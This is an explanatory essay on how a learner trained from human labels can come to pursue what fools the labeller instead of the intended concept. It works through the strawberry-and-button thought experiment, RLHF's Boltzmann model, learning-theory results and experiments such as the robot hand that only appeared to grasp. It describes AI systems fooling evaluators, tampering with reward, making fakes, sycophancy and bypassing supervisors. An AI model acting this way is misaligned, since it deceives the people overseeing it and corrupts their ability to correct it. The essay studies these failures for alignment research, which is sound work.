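# Learning a target concept when human labellers can be fooled or queried

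## Teaching a concept through a person's labels

Machine-learning systems often learn a concept from labelled examples. A person, called the labeller, marks which cases belong to some category, and a training algorithm adjusts the system, called the learner, until its outputs agree with the marks. The category the trainers have in mind is the target concept.

A label records what the labeller believes, and that belief can be wrong. So besides the target concept there is a second one, the believed concept, which covers everything the labeller would accept as an instance, given what the labeller can see and work out. Labelling works because the two nearly coincide in ordinary cases. For a system that only sorts photographs, the mismatch causes a modest error rate. It matters much more when the learner acts on what it has learnt and produces its own instances, because it may then produce things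 that the labeller would accept but that fall outside the target concept.

### A strawberry on a pedestal

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a thought experiment in which trainers want an AI system to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. One person chooses objects, some of them strawberries, and places them in view. Another watches the pedestal and presses a button to mark a positive example whenever they see what looks like a strawberry. After training, the system makes or fetches its own objects, perhaps with the second person still at the button.

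That second person is the labeller, and her label comes at the end of a causal chain:

strawberry on the pedestal → its appearance → the labeller's belief → the button press

Yudkowsky's version starts further back, at the strawberry farm. Stages nearer the fruit are upstream of those nearer the button. The webcam is on a side branch, because the object also causes the image that the learner receives. The trainers want to single out the fruit, but they can only indicate it with a button press several steps downstream.

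Everyone involved knows well enough what a strawberry is, but conveying that concept is difficult. *Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) focuses on this difficulty and sets aside the question of what strawberries really are, along with side effects such as mugging someone for the fruit. In the discussion below that Arbital entry, a concept is something that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances. An agent's goal concept picks out the worlds it tries to bring about.

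On that definition there are a lot of candidates. "Real strawberry" sorts the training cases correctly. So does "object from a strawberry farm", and so do "object that the labeller takes for a strawberry" and "event that ends with the button pressed". If every training object was either a real farm strawberry or something plainly different, and the labeller never erred, all four give the same answer every time. The labels then contain nothing that favours one over another. (Yudkowsky also argues that the downstream candidates fit better once errors creep in, which is a further claim and needs its own defence.)

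### Pixels, beliefs and buttons

The candidate concepts lead to different results once the learner starts to act. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, pointed out that a learner whose goal concerns the webcam image itself could achieve it by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its own camera. Anyone in the room would see the trick. The goal covers sense data, but the trainers meant it to cover the causes of sense data. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the general problem that training works through what the agent perceives, while the result people want, an apricot on a plate in that example, is in the environment.

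Yudkowsky proposed testing progress on this by building an algorithm that has a causal model of its surroundings and can spoof its own senses, then showing that it still pursues the object itself.

A goal about the labeller's belief could survive much of that test, because her belief is a state of the world outside the learner and one of the causes of the label. If she looks straight at the pedestal, a learner with this goal gains nothing by fooling its own webcam, but it has reason to make a realistic plastic strawberry. Such an object is a lookalike, meaning something outside the target concept that resembles real instances closely enough to fool a labeller. Teaching a system to care about the world beyond its sensors is therefore not enough, because that world includes people's beliefs.

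If the learner's goal is to have the button pressed, it can achieve that without supplying any fruit or making the labeller believe there is some. In Yudkowsky's example, the learner builds a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. The labeller may know that the pedestal is empty. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) discusses this kind of interference as reward tampering. Its extreme case is an advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value.

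These distinctions affect which precautions work. A locked cage around the button would stop the running robot but wouldn't help with plastic fruit, because the labeller would press the button willingly. It is also unclear whether a supervisor with an override would help. Yudkowsky replies that the supervisor becomes another person for the AI to model and then manipulate or bypass.

### Slips, mistakes and deception

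The effect of a wrong label depends on its cause. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The error has nothing to do with the scarf. If such slips happen with strawberries and scarves alike, they add noise without favouring any particular wrong concept, and a larger sample outweighs them. But Yudkowsky points out that a learner that can observe the control room may notice that presses are more likely when there is a peel on the floor. For that learner, the slip is no longer random and counts as evidence for the button concept.

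A labeller's systematic mistakes recur on the same kind of case. If good plastic fruit fools her once, it will fool her again, and collecting more labels only makes the pattern clearer. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and a learner can pick these errors up because they are regular. Adding labellers may not help either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) warns that mistakes can correlate across annotators, in which case averaging their answers preserves the mistake.

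A deceptive learner changes where the labeller's cases come from. Suppose a labeller misjudges one in a thousand of the objects that people happen to bring her. A learner that searches for whatever gets a positive label might find the kind of object she misjudges and make only that. Her error rate on its output would approach 100 per cent, even though her judgement had not got worse.

Some researchers reserve the word "deception" for intentional acts. The harm described here requires only deception in a weaker sense, where training strengthens a behaviour because that behaviour gives the labeller a false belief.

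### The hand in front of the ball

Human evaluators have been fooled in a small way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind on training systems from people's judgements, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the training rewarded this. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge, and reported that this dealt with the problem.

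The robot that Krakovna and colleagues say "learned to fool the human evaluator" need not have intended to deceive anyone. It tried movements, people preferred the ones that looked like grasping, and training made those more frequent. A rule about geometry, roughly "hand on the line between camera and ball", would have been enough to earn the reward. So a learner can end up optimizing for the believed concept without representing people or what they think. Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which works out the labeller's psychology, is much more capable than a system has to be to fail in this way.

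OpenAI published only an animation and a few sentences about the robot hand, with no count of how often training went this way, so the example shows that the failure can occur but not how often it does. The repair is also rather specific. The white lines worked because they brought the evaluators' belief closer to the truth, and somebody had to notice that the belief was false before adding them.

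Casper and colleagues treat the hand as a case of partial observability, where the labeller lacks relevant information, and consider this problem tractable within RLHF. They list the gaming of human evaluations as a fundamental problem that no improved version of RLHF would fully solve. The repair seems to me to separate the two problems in this case, because better evidence removed this trick but left the incentive to find others.

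### How comparisons become a reward

To see where that incentive comes from, it helps to go through the procedure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the version on which later work builds. It has two trainable parts. The policy chooses actions, and the reward model assigns a number to each step of behaviour. Training runs in a loop:

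1. The policy acts in its environment, and the software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the result.
2. The labeller watches each pair and picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the labeller's choices.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher on the reward model.

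Chatbots are trained the same way, except that the labeller compares pieces of text instead of clips, and the policy starts as a language model already trained on a large body of text.

Training a reward model on a person's labels is attractive because it takes little of that person's time. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across their experiments, people judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, so everything it learned from the labeller, including errors, was applied to a large amount of behaviour that no person saw.

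The contractors were instructed to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." That is sensible advice for getting consistent answers, but it also means the contractors judge only appearances. The researchers changed the tasks to match. The original robotics benchmarks penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, and the researchers removed the penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. Researchers can drop the invisible part of the goal from a benchmark, but in a real task it may be something the trainers care about.

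### The Boltzmann choice formula

Step 3 needs an assumption about how a person's choices relate to what the person values. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which says that people choose better options more often, and more reliably the larger the difference. Write G(a) for the return of clip a, meaning the total reward over all its steps (many versions give later steps less weight). The probability that the labeller prefers a to b is then

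P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · (G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The parameter β measures how reliably the labeller chooses the option with the higher return. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the higher return approaches 1. At β = 1, the labeller is equally likely to choose either option if their returns are equal, but chooses the better one with a probability of 73 per cent if the returns differ by 1 and 95 per cent if they differ by 3.

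The formula is a special case of a broader rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to β times its reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this rule to interpret many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. With only two clips, the probability of choosing clip a is e^(βG(a)) / (e^(βG(a)) + e^(βG(b))), and dividing top and bottom by e^(βG(a)) gives the sigmoid.

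The training algorithm has no access to G. It fits a reward model that makes the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. If the model gave the clip that the labeller chose a probability of 90 per cent, that choice adds about 0.1 to the sum, compared with about 2.3 if the model gave it 10 per cent.

Under these assumptions, noise in the labels does little harm. The sigmoid is invertible, so a known choice probability p determines the difference in returns, ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reviews the resulting guarantee that, if the labeller sees everything, the full set of choice probabilities determines the return of every course of behaviour up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which policy is best. Noise also supplies information, because a labeller who never erred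 would reveal only the ranking of the clips, not how far apart their returns are.

This method depends on labellers erring in the way the formula describes, often when two clips are nearly equal and almost never when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, so they also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random. This caps the probability of choosing the better clip at 95 per cent, however large the difference. The change allows for occasional random mistakes, but not for systematic ones, such as when labellers were fooled by a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

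Suppose labellers prefer the hovering hand to a clumsy but genuine grasp nine times in ten. The basic formula then assigns hovering a return that is ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β, higher than the grasp's. Ten thousand more comparisons would make this estimate more precise, but it would still wrongly rank hovering above the genuine grasp.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, examined a related weakness. Suppose a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Given that B is better, the standard model still predicts B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best choice as independent of the last. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, so that past choices inform predictions of later ones, and it predicted real players of a cooperative cooking game far more accurately. But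 it assumes that the reward function is known, whereas reward learning has to infer it. A system that had to do so from the same four walks could just as well conclude that the person likes route A.

Researchers still use the formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to agents that are still finding out what is rewarding, and adds the assumption that their estimates converge on the truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of their limitations. Lang and colleagues accept that real people are not Boltzmann rational. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those their model predicts. They keep the sigmoid but replace its input, the actual return, with the return the labeller expects after seeing only part of what happened.

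## Why the labeller's beliefs predict the labels better than the concept does

Yudkowsky concluded that the further downstream a concept lies in the causal chain leading to the labels, the better it should sort the training cases, provided the learner understands that part of the chain. He reasoned that strawberries are among the causes of the labeller's belief, so a concept about that belief already includes their influence, while a concept about the strawberry leaves out mistakes that happen later in the chain.

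Yudkowsky argued this informally. A short derivation from information theory supports it, and also shows how large the advantage is and when it disappears.

### Information along the causal chain

Let T record whether the object is a real strawberry, B whether the labeller believes it is one, and L the label. The mutual information I(B; L) measures, in bits, how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about L on average. I(B; L | T) measures this reduction for someone who already knows T.

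Suppose the object affects the label only through the labeller's belief. Anyone who knows B then learns nothing more about L from T, so I(T; L | B) = 0. The total information that T and B carry about L is the same whichever of them comes first:

I(B; L) + I(T; L | B) = I(T; L) + I(B; L | T)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(B; L) ≥ I(T; L). This is the data-processing inequality, and it means the labeller's belief is at least as informative about the label as the truth is.

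The gap between the two sides of the inequality is I(B; L | T), the information her belief adds about the label once the truth is known. If she is never wrong, the gap is zero and the two sides are equal. The derivation also assumes that the truth affects the label only through her belief. If a colleague cut some of the fruit open and corrected the labels, T could carry information about the label that B lacks.

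### Twenty lookalikes in a thousand

The inequality compares the best possible predictors. A real learner has to choose a concept from limited data, which a complicated concept can fit by chance. To deal with this, a learner using the minimum description length principle chooses the concept that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the concept plus the number needed to describe the labels given the concept. A label to which the concept gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe.

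Take 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lookalikes that the labeller marked positive. She labelled the rest correctly. "Real strawberry" gets those 20 labels wrong. If the learner treats the misses as 2 per cent noise, each correct prediction costs 0.029 bits and each miss costs 5.64:

980 × 0.029 + 20 × 5.64 ≈ 141 bits

"Looks real to the labeller" predicts every label correctly, so encoding the labels takes no additional bits. It needs fewer bits in total than "real strawberry" if its description is less than 141 bits longer.

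Other ways of coding the mistakes give similar figures. There are about 2^138 ways to choose 20 objects out of 1,000, so a plain list of the exceptions takes about 138 bits. If half the objects are real strawberries, a learner could notice that only the other half get wrong labels, which reduces the list to about 121 bits. That is 1,000 times the gap I(B; L | T) in the derivation.

A saving of 141 bits means the labels are more than 10^42 times as likely under the second concept as under the first. A learner would need an extremely strong prior preference for "real strawberry" to keep it.

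The margin also grows in proportion to the data. With 10,000 objects and the same share of lookalikes, encoding the misses takes about 1,414 bits, while the description of the labeller's judgement stays the same length. If that description took 1,000 extra bits, "real strawberry" would have the smaller total for about the first 7,100 objects and the larger total after that. If only one object in a thousand fooled the labeller, the switch would come at about 88,000 objects. So collecting more labels of the same kind eventually favours the wrong concept, and a learner that made plastic fruit to test its hypotheses would only add to the evidence for that concept.

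The labeller's beliefs predict the labels better than the concept does only if the mistakes have something in common. If the 20 wrong labels had been random slips, no short description would have predicted them, so "looks real to the labeller" would have done no better than the concept.

### The peel on the control-room floor

When the labeller slipped on the banana peel, she accidentally pressed the button and marked a scarf as a strawberry. Neither the object nor her belief about it explains that label. If this happens once in 1,000 cases, the hypothesis "looks real to the labeller" mispredicts one label, and correcting it takes about 11 bits. The hypothesis "the button goes down" predicts all 1,000 labels correctly.

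Yudkowsky concludes that if only predictive accuracy matters and the learner understands enough, the best model of the labels will "always" be whatever makes the button go down. That is too strong once description length also counts. A learner that can't see the button has to predict each press from its causes, and a rule about peels on the floor might well take more than 11 bits to state. After a single accident, it is better to treat the scarf as noise. If the peels keep appearing, the rule eventually saves more bits than it takes to state. But if the learner can see the button, "the button goes down" is short and fits the labels perfectly from the start.

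### Random errors and malicious errors

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a labeller who gets each answer wrong independently with the same probability η. They asked when a learner can find a rule that is probably approximately correct, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it disagrees with the true rule on less than a fraction ε of cases.

Their method is simply to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with a noisy label only when the label is wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is η. A rule that differs from it on a fraction d of cases has an expected rate of

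d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

As long as η is below one half, this is larger than η. Every wrong rule therefore does worse than the true one on average, and a bad rule, with d at least ε, does worse by at least ε(1 − 2η). The learner only needs enough examples to make that difference visible. For N candidate rules and a known upper limit η on the error rate, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

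Angluin and Laird's running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The official wants to be 98 per cent sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80 per cent of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules. If the searches are always right, 55 travellers are enough. If up to a fifth of searches give the wrong answer, about 1,600 are enough, and if up to two fifths do, about 14,400. If half are wrong, the labels contain no information, so no sample is large enough.

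The result depends on errors being equally likely for every kind of case. Angluin and Laird give an example where they are not. Two kinds of item, a and b, both belong to the target concept. Item a makes up 10 per cent of cases and gets the wrong label 60 per cent of the time. Item b makes up 90 per cent and gets the wrong label 48 per cent of the time. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the labels, so the average error rate is still below one half. But the rule "only b" disagrees with 47.2 per cent, and a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it.

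A labeller's average error rate can be a poor guide to whether a learner can recover the target concept from her labels. Suppose two people are asked to label real strawberries. One gives a random 40 per cent of objects the wrong label, while the other is wrong about only 2 per cent, but these are always plastic strawberries. With enough data, a learner can recover the concept from the first person's labels, because most of her labels on any kind of object are right. The second person's labels are identical to those of someone who meant to include plastic strawberries, so a learner can't tell which concept she intended, however many labels she gives.

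Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case, where an adversary who knows the target concept replaces a fraction β of the examples with anything it likes. They proved that, for almost any interesting class of concepts, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless β is less than ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing power it has. To guarantee 90 per cent accuracy, for example, fewer than one example in eleven can be corrupted.

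The proof uses two concepts that the adversary can make indistinguishable. For example, these could be "real strawberry" and "looks like a strawberry", which agree on ordinary strawberries and on scarves, but disagree on plastic strawberries and on real ones too misshapen to recognise. Suppose the target is "real strawberry", and a tenth of the positive examples are misshapen. The adversary replaces one positive example in eleven with plastic, so the learner sees nine ordinary strawberries for every misshapen one and every plastic one. Now suppose the target is "looks like a strawberry", a tenth of the positive examples are plastic, and the adversary inserts misshapen fruit instead. The learner sees the same mixture, and the negative examples work the same way, so it has to guess. A wrong guess means errors on a tenth of the cases.

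*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still starts from this contrast. Algorithms can learn to any accuracy under random noise below one half, whereas in the adversarial models the noise rate essentially sets a lower limit on the error. A labeller who is consistently fooled falls somewhere between the two. She is not trying to defeat the learner and does not choose the examples. But random noise is harmless because its errors average out, and hers do not.

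Both papers offer some reassurance about sorting. If the learner copies the second labeller perfectly, it will be wrong about only 2 per cent of objects like those in training. But the guarantees cover only such objects, and Kearns and Li point out that a hypothesis can ignore very unlikely examples because they add so little error. A learner that makes its own objects can make the unlikely ones common. Kearns and Li judge an algorithm by the true concept, so they say they are not asking it to "fit the noise". Ordinary training uses only the labels, so it rewards fitting the labeller's mistakes.

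### Students that copy their supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of predictable errors directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong student models on labels from weaker supervisor models and measured the students against the true answers. In one experiment, the supervisors and students were both linear classifiers trained on the internal features that a model in the GPT-4 family computes for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features, while the students used all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

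These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors' labels more often than those labels were correct, which suggests they had copied errors. The researchers then flipped some of the true labels at random to match the supervisors' error rate. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random noise to one supervisor's labels, and the students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was without the noise, so training had removed the noise but not the supervisor's own mistakes.

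Burns and colleagues also found that when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in small image-recognition networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early on, and further training can undo some of the gain. This is roughly what the description-length calculation predicts, although that calculation concerns sample size rather than training time.

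Later work on weak supervisors mostly refines this account. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports theoretical work in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to be corrected. The supervisors in the 2023 experiments were models, though, and people make different mistakes.

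### What the argument needs

If the training data contains no cases where the labeller was fooled, the labeller's beliefs and the concept predict the labels equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal counterpart for systems that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the process that produces them is learnable, every agent that meets the paper's standard of robust capability will report the evaluator's best guess instead of the truth. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the paper shows only a risk that agents will do this. Careful labelling therefore removes the evidence that favours the believed concept without providing evidence against it.

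The learner must also have some way of representing what the labeller accepts, though the robot hand showed that this need not be a theory of her mind. A learner that can't represent her judgement separately can still go wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a learner that settles on whichever of its available descriptions of the world comes closest to the feedback. If those descriptions can't separate approval from accuracy, it learns a mixture of the two. The paper makes sweeping claims about real systems, but this step only requires the learner to lack a distinction that the feedback depends on.

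To learn the believed concept, the learner also needs a moderate preference for simplicity. Without one, nothing favours that concept over "strawberry, or one of these 20 objects", which fits the training labels equally well. If the preference is very strong, the learner keeps "real strawberry" despite 20 mismatches with the labels. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe the hope that because neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, the intended behaviour might be the simplest good fit and training might correct the labellers' errors. They add that some errors are simple too. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is a short rule that accounts for a lot of feedback.

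Their small arithmetic experiment shows that a model can keep accepting wrong answers with little pressure from the reward to do so. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. If the draws are even across that range, both responses to a wrong answer earn the same on average, so always agreeing scores as well as doing the sum. The model was already inclined to agree, and this reward gave it no incentive to change. Its false-positive rate was 47.4 per cent at the start and 47.9 per cent after ordinary training.

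The calculation also assumes that the learner will pursue whichever concept best predicts the labels. A learner could instead model the goal as real strawberries and the labels as coming from a person who is sometimes fooled by plastic ones. That account also predicts all 1,000 labels, though its description is longer. Fit to the labels can't rule it out, but a training procedure that uses one concept both to predict the labels and to set the goal can't represent it.

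### Why the failure may appear late

How many extra bits "looks real to the labeller" needs depends on what the learner has already modelled. A learner with a model of fruit but not of people would have to encode how human sight and judgement work, while one that already has a detailed model of people only has to refer to it. Suppose the number of extra bits falls from 1,000 to 50 while the training set stays the same. The total for "real strawberry" is at first 859 bits smaller than the total for "looks real to the labeller", and later 91 bits larger. Tests during the first period would have found a learner that aimed at real fruit.

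Yudkowsky says this may be a "context disaster", his term for when a system behaves well during development and fails in later circumstances. This can happen only if the learner is still revising its concept when it comes to understand the labeller. If the trainers stop the concept from changing before then, or restrict the learner to upstream concepts and the restriction holds, a better understanding of people need not change the goal.

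Experiments with weak supervisors give some evidence that more capable models are less prone to learning their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues expected larger student models to copy more of these errors, but the larger students agreed with them less, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The researchers were reluctant to extend the result to human labellers. Their students had no special preparation for predicting a smaller model's errors, whereas a system trained on human writing is likely to become very good at predicting what people will think and say. This objection seems right, but it only explains why the trend might reverse with human labellers.

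*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, notes that versions of several frontier models saved during training have reasoned explicitly about what the grader, an automated scoring process, would accept, without any special prompting. A model can reason this way without having the grader's approval as a goal. But a learner that starts with this kind of knowledge may never go through the early period in which "real strawberry" is the better explanation of its labels.

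## Training on lookalike examples

In the calculation with 20 lookalikes, the plastic fruit had fooled the labeller, so the labels counted against "real strawberry". Trainers who expect this problem could buy plastic strawberries, put them on the pedestal and have the labeller mark them as negative. Yudkowsky describes the task as getting a strawberry, "and not a fake plastic strawberry either", and negative examples seem a natural way to teach the second part. How much these examples help depends on who knows that the fruit is plastic.

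### Who knows that the strawberry is plastic

The table compares three concepts a learner might settle on. "Looks real from the labeller's chair" covers anything the labeller would accept on sight. "Would convince the trainers" covers anything people would accept even if they knew everything the trainers know, including where each object came from. The entries assume that the learner treats every label as correct.

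| How the plastic strawberry got there | Label | Real strawberry | Looks real from the labeller's chair | Would convince the trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainers bought it as a fake and told the labeller | Negative | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| It slipped in among the fruit and fooled everyone | Positive | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| The learner made it and nobody else knows | Positive | Fails | Fits | Fits |

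"The button goes down" fits every row, because the button press is the label.

Known fakes rule out the concept "looks real from the chair". Twenty of them among 1,000 objects give that concept the same 141-bit penalty that the fooled labels give "real strawberry". But they can't rule out "would convince the trainers", because someone has to know that a strawberry is plastic to label it negative, so a fake that fooled the trainers can never be among the negative examples. The labeller's believed concept also changes when she hears what the trainers bought. She now accepts only what gets past all of them, and a learner can still aim for that by making a better fake.

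Training on lookalikes still helps. People who know each object's origin are harder to fool than someone who watches a pedestal. A concept that refers to everything the trainers know also probably takes longer to describe than "real strawberry", although the difference is smaller for a learner that already models people well. If no fake fools the trainers, both concepts fit the labels perfectly, and a preference for short descriptions favours "real strawberry".

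One undetected fake among the 1,000 objects need not change which concept the learner favours, because the learner can treat its label as noise using about 11 bits, as with the scarf. If the learner can't tell the fake from real fruit either, it can't see that the label conflicts with "real strawberry" until its perception improves.

A learner that makes a plastic strawberry itself can record what the object is made of, so it doesn't have to detect the fake by sight. If a labeller is fooled and marks the object positive, the label conflicts with "real strawberry", and nobody else has the information to correct it. Yudkowsky treats fakes that slip in by accident and fakes that the AI generates alike, since both lead the best-fitting boundary to include a model of what convinces a person. Accidental fakes are rare because suppliers seldom mix up their stock, but a learner can generate any number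 of fakes.

A model trained on known fakes can also make a cruder mistake, which is to learn to reject only those kinds of fake. If they all came from one toy shop, the rule "looks like a strawberry and has no moulding seam" would fit every label, but it would also accept a wax strawberry. The trainers could then add wax fruit to the examples, and keep adding any other fakes the model accepts.

### Search, label, retrain

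Adversarial training turns that response into a procedure:

1. People or programs search for cases that the current model gets wrong.
2. Labellers give those cases the correct label.
3. Engineers add the cases to the training set, retrain the model and start again.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of the loop on a concept that only people could judge. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had one language model continue short stories by a sentence and trained a second, the classifier, to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They started with about 166,000 labelled excerpts and, over three rounds, added continuations that the classifier had wrongly accepted. Contractors wrote the first batch by hand, and a language model paraphrased those to make the second. For the third, contractors used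 an editing tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The loop roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but it did not eliminate failures. It had almost no room to improve results on ordinary stories, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations. Both classifiers were set so strictly that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

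The remaining failures seemed milder to the researcher who rated them. In one of the worst, a character who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too.

Such a loop can add a failure to the training set only if a labeller recognises it. In this exercise, a contractor could submit a continuation only if the classifier scored it as safe and the contractor believed that it described an injury, so an injury that no contractor recognised could never be added as a failure. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that their oversight could detect a catastrophe in any new example, and they chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them. That assumption is doubtful for plastic strawberries, which labellers may mistake for real ones.

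The loop stopped well before that limit. Contractors facing the stronger classifiers tended to submit borderline cases, but when the researchers attacked the same classifiers with their own tricks, they found direct injuries that the classifiers had missed. The labellers could easily have recognised these failures if somebody had found them earlier.

Later work automated the search. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that a chosen reward model overrates. When an answer scores above a threshold on the target, the attacker's reward is

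R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is a second reward model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. Take λ = 1.5. An answer that scores 2 on the target and −2 on the second model earns the attacker 5 points.

The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then paired each bad answer with an ordinary one, marked the bad one as rejected, and retrained the models. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working. With the retrained reward models, RLHF could run three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit their errors.

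No person labelled those pairs. The method instead treats strong disagreement between two reward models as a sign that an answer is bad, which works when one model has copied human judgement poorly. It can't find an answer that wrongly impresses people if both models have learnt the same mistake. An answer that scores 2 on both gives the attacker a reward of 2 − 3 = −1, so the search avoids it. When the attack stops working, any remaining failures may be answers that both models wrongly score highly.

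Trainers can correctly label fakes they couldn't spot by eye if they make the fakes themselves. Someone who casts a strawberry in plastic knows the right label even if no inspection could reveal it. An expert can also find the right label by cutting the fruit open, but this costs more. The loop stops working once the learner makes better fakes than any the trainers can detect or make.

### Altered photographs and hurried viewers

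If people and machines failed on entirely different cases, labellers would easily recognise any machine failure that a search found. Experiments with adversarial perturbations test how far the failures overlap. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a photograph's pixels, calculated to make a neural network misclassify it.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) calculated such changes using ten networks and a filter that imitates the blurring in human vision. They limited the change at each pixel to 32 brightness levels out of 255. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted visual processing, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same change applied upside down, which degraded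 the image about as much but hardly affected the networks.

Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. For spiders and snakes, the figures were 19 and 16 out of 24, and for broccoli and cabbage, 21 and 23 out of 32. In another test, viewers chose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog". They picked the targeted answer more than half the time, so the changes did more than blur the picture.

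People without a time limit generally still saw the original object. The researchers could say that they had fooled anyone only because these unhurried viewers supplied the correct answer. They noted that an attempt to fool unhurried people would need a better source of truth than people's visual labels. The strawberry trainers have the same difficulty, since they can count the labeller's mistakes only if they have a more reliable source.

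Much of the same team returned to the question in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Its first experiment matches the 2018 study in design and participant numbers, so it is probably a new analysis of the same data rather than a replication. Participants made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down control, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). When 50 people judged cats and dogs without a time limit, they still made more errors on the altered pictures, 13.5 per cent against 8.9. The researchers acknowledge that changes this large may have hidden useful details.

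Their other experiments used smaller changes and no time limit. About 390 people in each saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. On average, they chose the same version as the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When no pixel in these pictures changed by more than 2 levels, people agreed with the networks 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that had not been used to make the changes. People asked to name the object in a single altered picture made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels.

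RLHF labellers also choose between pairs, so a bias of this kind could enter a reward model. By the Boltzmann formula, a 52 per cent preference corresponds to a difference in return of only 0.08/β, compared with 2.2/β for the hovering hand. A bias that small would mostly matter when the two options were otherwise nearly tied.

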